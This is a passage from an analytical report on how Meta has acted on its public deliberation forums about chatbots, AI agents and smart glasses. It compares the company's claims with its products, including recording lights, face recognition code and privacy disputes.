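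## What has Meta said it did with the results?

Meta has named one specific feature that came out of a Community Forum, the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse. It also credits the 2023 chatbot forum with influencing several design choices. On its pages about the three later forums, which covered AI agents and AI glasses, it names no decision that the results changed.

The table sorts the claims on Meta's forum pages, which the company last updated between March and June 2026.

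| Forum | What Meta says about the results | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | They "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist | Named product change |
| Chatbots, 2023 | They guided user notifications and a more neutral default for agents | Product change, loosely described |
| Chatbots, 2023 | They informed the approach to chatbot memory | Influence on strategy |
| AI agents, 2024 | They offer a "helpful perspective" | Expression of interest |
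| AI agents, 2025 | The forum could serve as a "blueprint" | Expression of interest |
| AI glasses, 2025 | Product teams receive briefings | Expression of interest |

### What Meta credits to the earlier forums

Mute assist is an automatic speech detection feature that Meta offers to people who build public worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Outsiders can check that the feature exists, but it is harder to tell whether Meta would have built it without the forum.

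Meta's claims about the 2023 forum are vaguer. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that participants wanted to control personalisation and know what data a chatbot was using, and that this guided features "such as user notifications". Meta doesn't identify the notifications, which could be, for example, labels on AI-generated pictures or messages that the chatbot has saved something. Meta also says the forum helped a team of design and product experts choose a more neutral experience as the default for AI agents, and mentions participants' concern for vulnerable users.

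"Neutral" presumably means less human-like, though Meta doesn't define it. If so, the results would also have allowed a different decision. Broxmeyer, writing as a governance director at Meta, reported in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that most participants came to think chatbots could be human-like as long as people were informed. Another company could have cited that finding to justify a more human-like default with a disclosure. Meta says it made the more cautious choice, but that choice depended on its own judgement as well as the results.

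Meta now describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it. In April 2024 Broxmeyer attributed the same view to "a majority". Both descriptions could be accurate, but the stronger one makes it easier to overlook the people who disagreed. Meta also doesn't say what its memory strategy is, including whether memory should be on by default. Participants in the October 2024 forum preferred an active choice to that default.

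### What Meta says about the forums on agents and glasses

The lack of named decisions is most surprising for the October 2024 forum, because Meta has had two years to act on it. Meta calls the findings "a helpful perspective on global attitudes towards personalized AI experiences" and then turns to "personal superintelligence", its term for very powerful AI tailored to the individual. Participants had discussed what an agent should remember and when it should ask questions, and letting an agent remember a train seat preference does not imply support for superintelligence.

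Meta's page also leaves out one of the findings that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in April 2025, that participants favoured human-like agents able to respond to emotional cues. Meta gives no reason. It seems unlikely that the company was simply picking findings that help it sell products, since this one supports a more engaging agent. Meta may have wanted to avoid a contentious subject, or someone may have just been shortening the page. Readers of the page would not learn that participants had discussed the question.

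Meta hopes the Industry-Wide Forum can be "a blueprint for continued discussion and collaboration" among companies. Rob Sherman, its vice president for AI policy and deputy chief privacy officer, said in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's release on the results that the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together to make agents responsive to people's needs. He did not mention any change to an agent.

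Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, was a little more specific, saying the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas at Cohere: security, privacy, and safeguards". That may well be true, but a result that confirms a company's existing priorities gives it no reason to act differently. The release quotes nobody from Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal or DoorDash.

On the glasses forum, Meta says that its wearables product teams "receive briefings on this work to help inform their ongoing work". It is too early to expect much more, since the lab published its reports on the forum only in June 2026.

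### The promises of April 2025

When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the results of the October 2024 forum, it also listed four changes made to the programme after feedback from "stakeholders".

The first was that Meta would disclose more about how it was acting on results, on a web page that it would update throughout the year. It has partly kept this promise. The page on the 2023 forum now describes several uses of the results, whereas in April 2024 Broxmeyer said only that Meta's teams "have been reviewing these findings". The page on the 2024 forum, the subject of the announcement, describes none. Each page gives only the date of its latest revision, which doesn't show whether Meta updated it during 2025.

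The lab also promised to hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022, to tell them what it had found and how Meta had responded. Meta's forum pages don't mention these calls, but that is weak evidence that they didn't happen, because the lab was to host them and could have done so without public notice. The calls matter because participants gave up hours of their time and are well placed to judge whether Meta's summary matches what they said.

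The third change was research on using AI in deliberation, which a team of Meta's AI experts had already begun with the lab. They were looking at ways to identify themes in the discussions in real time and to help participants engage with the experts in plenary sessions. At the glasses forum seven months later, participants could question a chatbot about the briefing. It is unclear whether the chatbot resulted from this partnership.

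Meta also said it was supporting a consortium of independent researchers who would evaluate the forum data and publish papers, with an academic conference planned for later in 2025. Serban's paper on the Indian results fits this description, but nothing connects it to the consortium. It is unclear whether the conference took place.

### Meta's human rights report

Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 has only one sentence on the forums, in a passage about responsible AI. The sentence refers to AI agents and lists the forums among the consultations that informed Meta's work. Meta does not mention the glasses forum, even though the report has a separate passage on wearable technology.

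The same report shows that Meta can account for outside advice in detail. It covers the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations, like a forum's results, don't. The Board recommended that Meta give users more detail about its content decisions, and Meta describes the more detailed notices it introduced in response. Meta also reports that how often it notifies users when it enforces its rules increased by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

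The comparison is slightly unfair to the forums, because a request for more detailed notices is easier to follow up than a finding that people value transparency. But some forum conclusions are just as specific, such as the October 2024 participants' view that agents should ask clarifying questions before producing anything. Meta could say whether its agents now do this.

The report also describes safeguards that participants might have welcomed. One lets Meta AI summarise a user's WhatsApp messages without anyone at Meta being able to read them. Meta doesn't say that a forum led to this, and more evidence would be needed to show that one did.

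### How the conclusions compare with Meta's glasses

Comparing Meta's products with a forum's conclusions can show whether participants are getting what they asked for, but not whether Meta considered the results. The company may have made a matching product for other reasons, or made a conflicting one after considering the results and deciding otherwise.

The glasses now on sale come close to the recording option with the most support among participants in both countries, under which the glasses record only when told to. The wearer has to press a button or speak a command before the camera takes a photo or video, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*.

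Participants also worried about bystanders, and Meta has added protections for the small light that shows when the camera is recording. In July 2026 it announced that its second-generation glasses would shut off the camera if someone tampered with the light or destroyed it. Some wearers had been covering the light after they started recording. Kashif (2026) reports in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* that a mandatory update now makes the glasses check the light continuously. In September, Meta also launched glasses with no camera, priced from $349.

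Many things besides the forum could explain these changes. Meta's glasses had included a recording light since 2021, four years before participants met. People were using Meta's Facebook Marketplace to advertise services that disable the light. The company also faced a lawsuit alleging that workers in Kenya had viewed intimate footage from users' glasses while reviewing material for AI training.

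A reported prototype fits the conclusions much less well. The Financial Times reported in July that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask the AI what they had seen or heard. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while the glasses did this. Neither Meta nor the user would be able to access the raw footage.

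The reported prototype resembles the proposal for glasses that record without the wearer's involvement, which only a minority in each country supported after deliberating. The match isn't exact, because a wearer might have to switch the feature on, and participants might feel differently about photos that nobody can look at. Meta declined to comment on prototypes but said its glasses "need to be loved by both people wearing them and those around them". Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, welcomed the protection for the recording light but found it odd given the reported prototype.

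Face recognition is harder to compare because the forum's proposals on processing and recording didn't cover it, and Meta doesn't mention it in its summary of the results. But *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from January 2026, two months after the forum, the company's AI app contained code for a system known internally as NameTag. The code could turn faces captured by the glasses into biometric signatures. It was on more than 50 million phones, though Meta had not activated it.

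Meta removed the face recognition code in June, one day after the magazine WIRED revealed it. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta said it had made no final decision on face recognition and denied that the timing of the removal was related to WIRED's report. In *VICTORY*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public outcry for the removal. In September, a new lawsuit accused Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop face recognition for the glasses, according to Kimery's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (2026).

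Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has given his own answer to the forum's question about how privacy expectations will change. In Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*, he compares smart glasses with the first camera phones, which were also controversial, and says that "social learning" has to happen. But the forum's participants didn't expect their own views on recording to change much as the glasses spread.

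### Can a company consult the public on its own products?

The main criticism of a forum like this is that Meta helps choose the questions and can ignore the answers. It can ask people how they want to control a product without asking whether they want the product to exist. If they choose the option with the most control, Meta can present this as public support for its plans.

The dispute over face recognition shows why the choice of question matters. In April 2026, 75 civil liberties, labour and women's groups wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking him to abandon face recognition on Meta's glasses (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2026). Their letter doesn't mention the forums, but the groups reject the kind of choice that the forums offer. They argue that design changes, opt-outs and "incremental safeguards" cannot solve the problem, because a wearer has no way to get consent from everyone in view.

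They also ask Meta to engage with "affected communities" and independent privacy experts before it decides anything about biometric identification. A forum would only partly meet that demand. The groups worry about victims of stalking and domestic violence, among others, and a sample of about 300 people may include few of them. Even if all of them objected to a feature, a large majority of participants could still favour it.

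The signatories give another reason for distrust, quoting internal Meta documents, which the press had reported in February, about launching face recognition during a "dynamic political environment" when civil society groups would be "focused on other concerns". If that was the plan, Meta was consulting the public on some features of its glasses while hoping to avoid scrutiny of face recognition.

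Meta says it develops the educational materials with Stanford's lab and other outside experts, and outside reviewers vetted the briefings for both November 2025 forums. This is good protection against a slanted briefing, but it helps less if the most important question never reaches the agenda.

Publishing the results is a stronger safeguard. The lab had already announced a finding that Meta's 2024 page omits, so anyone can see the omission. Similarly, the tables from the glasses forum would let anyone compare a future product with what participants said. Meta links to the lab's report on the Industry-Wide Forum's results, so readers don't have to rely on the company's summary.

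Meta also defends asking broad questions. It looks for topics that "affect an entire governance category, not just a single product", and says the results can influence many decisions over a long period. Broad questions suit a technology that changes quickly, since a finding about consent will outlast any particular pair of glasses. But they also make Meta's claims of influence very hard to check. If the forum had asked whether glasses should identify strangers, anyone could have compared the answer with Meta's eventual decision on whether to release that feature.
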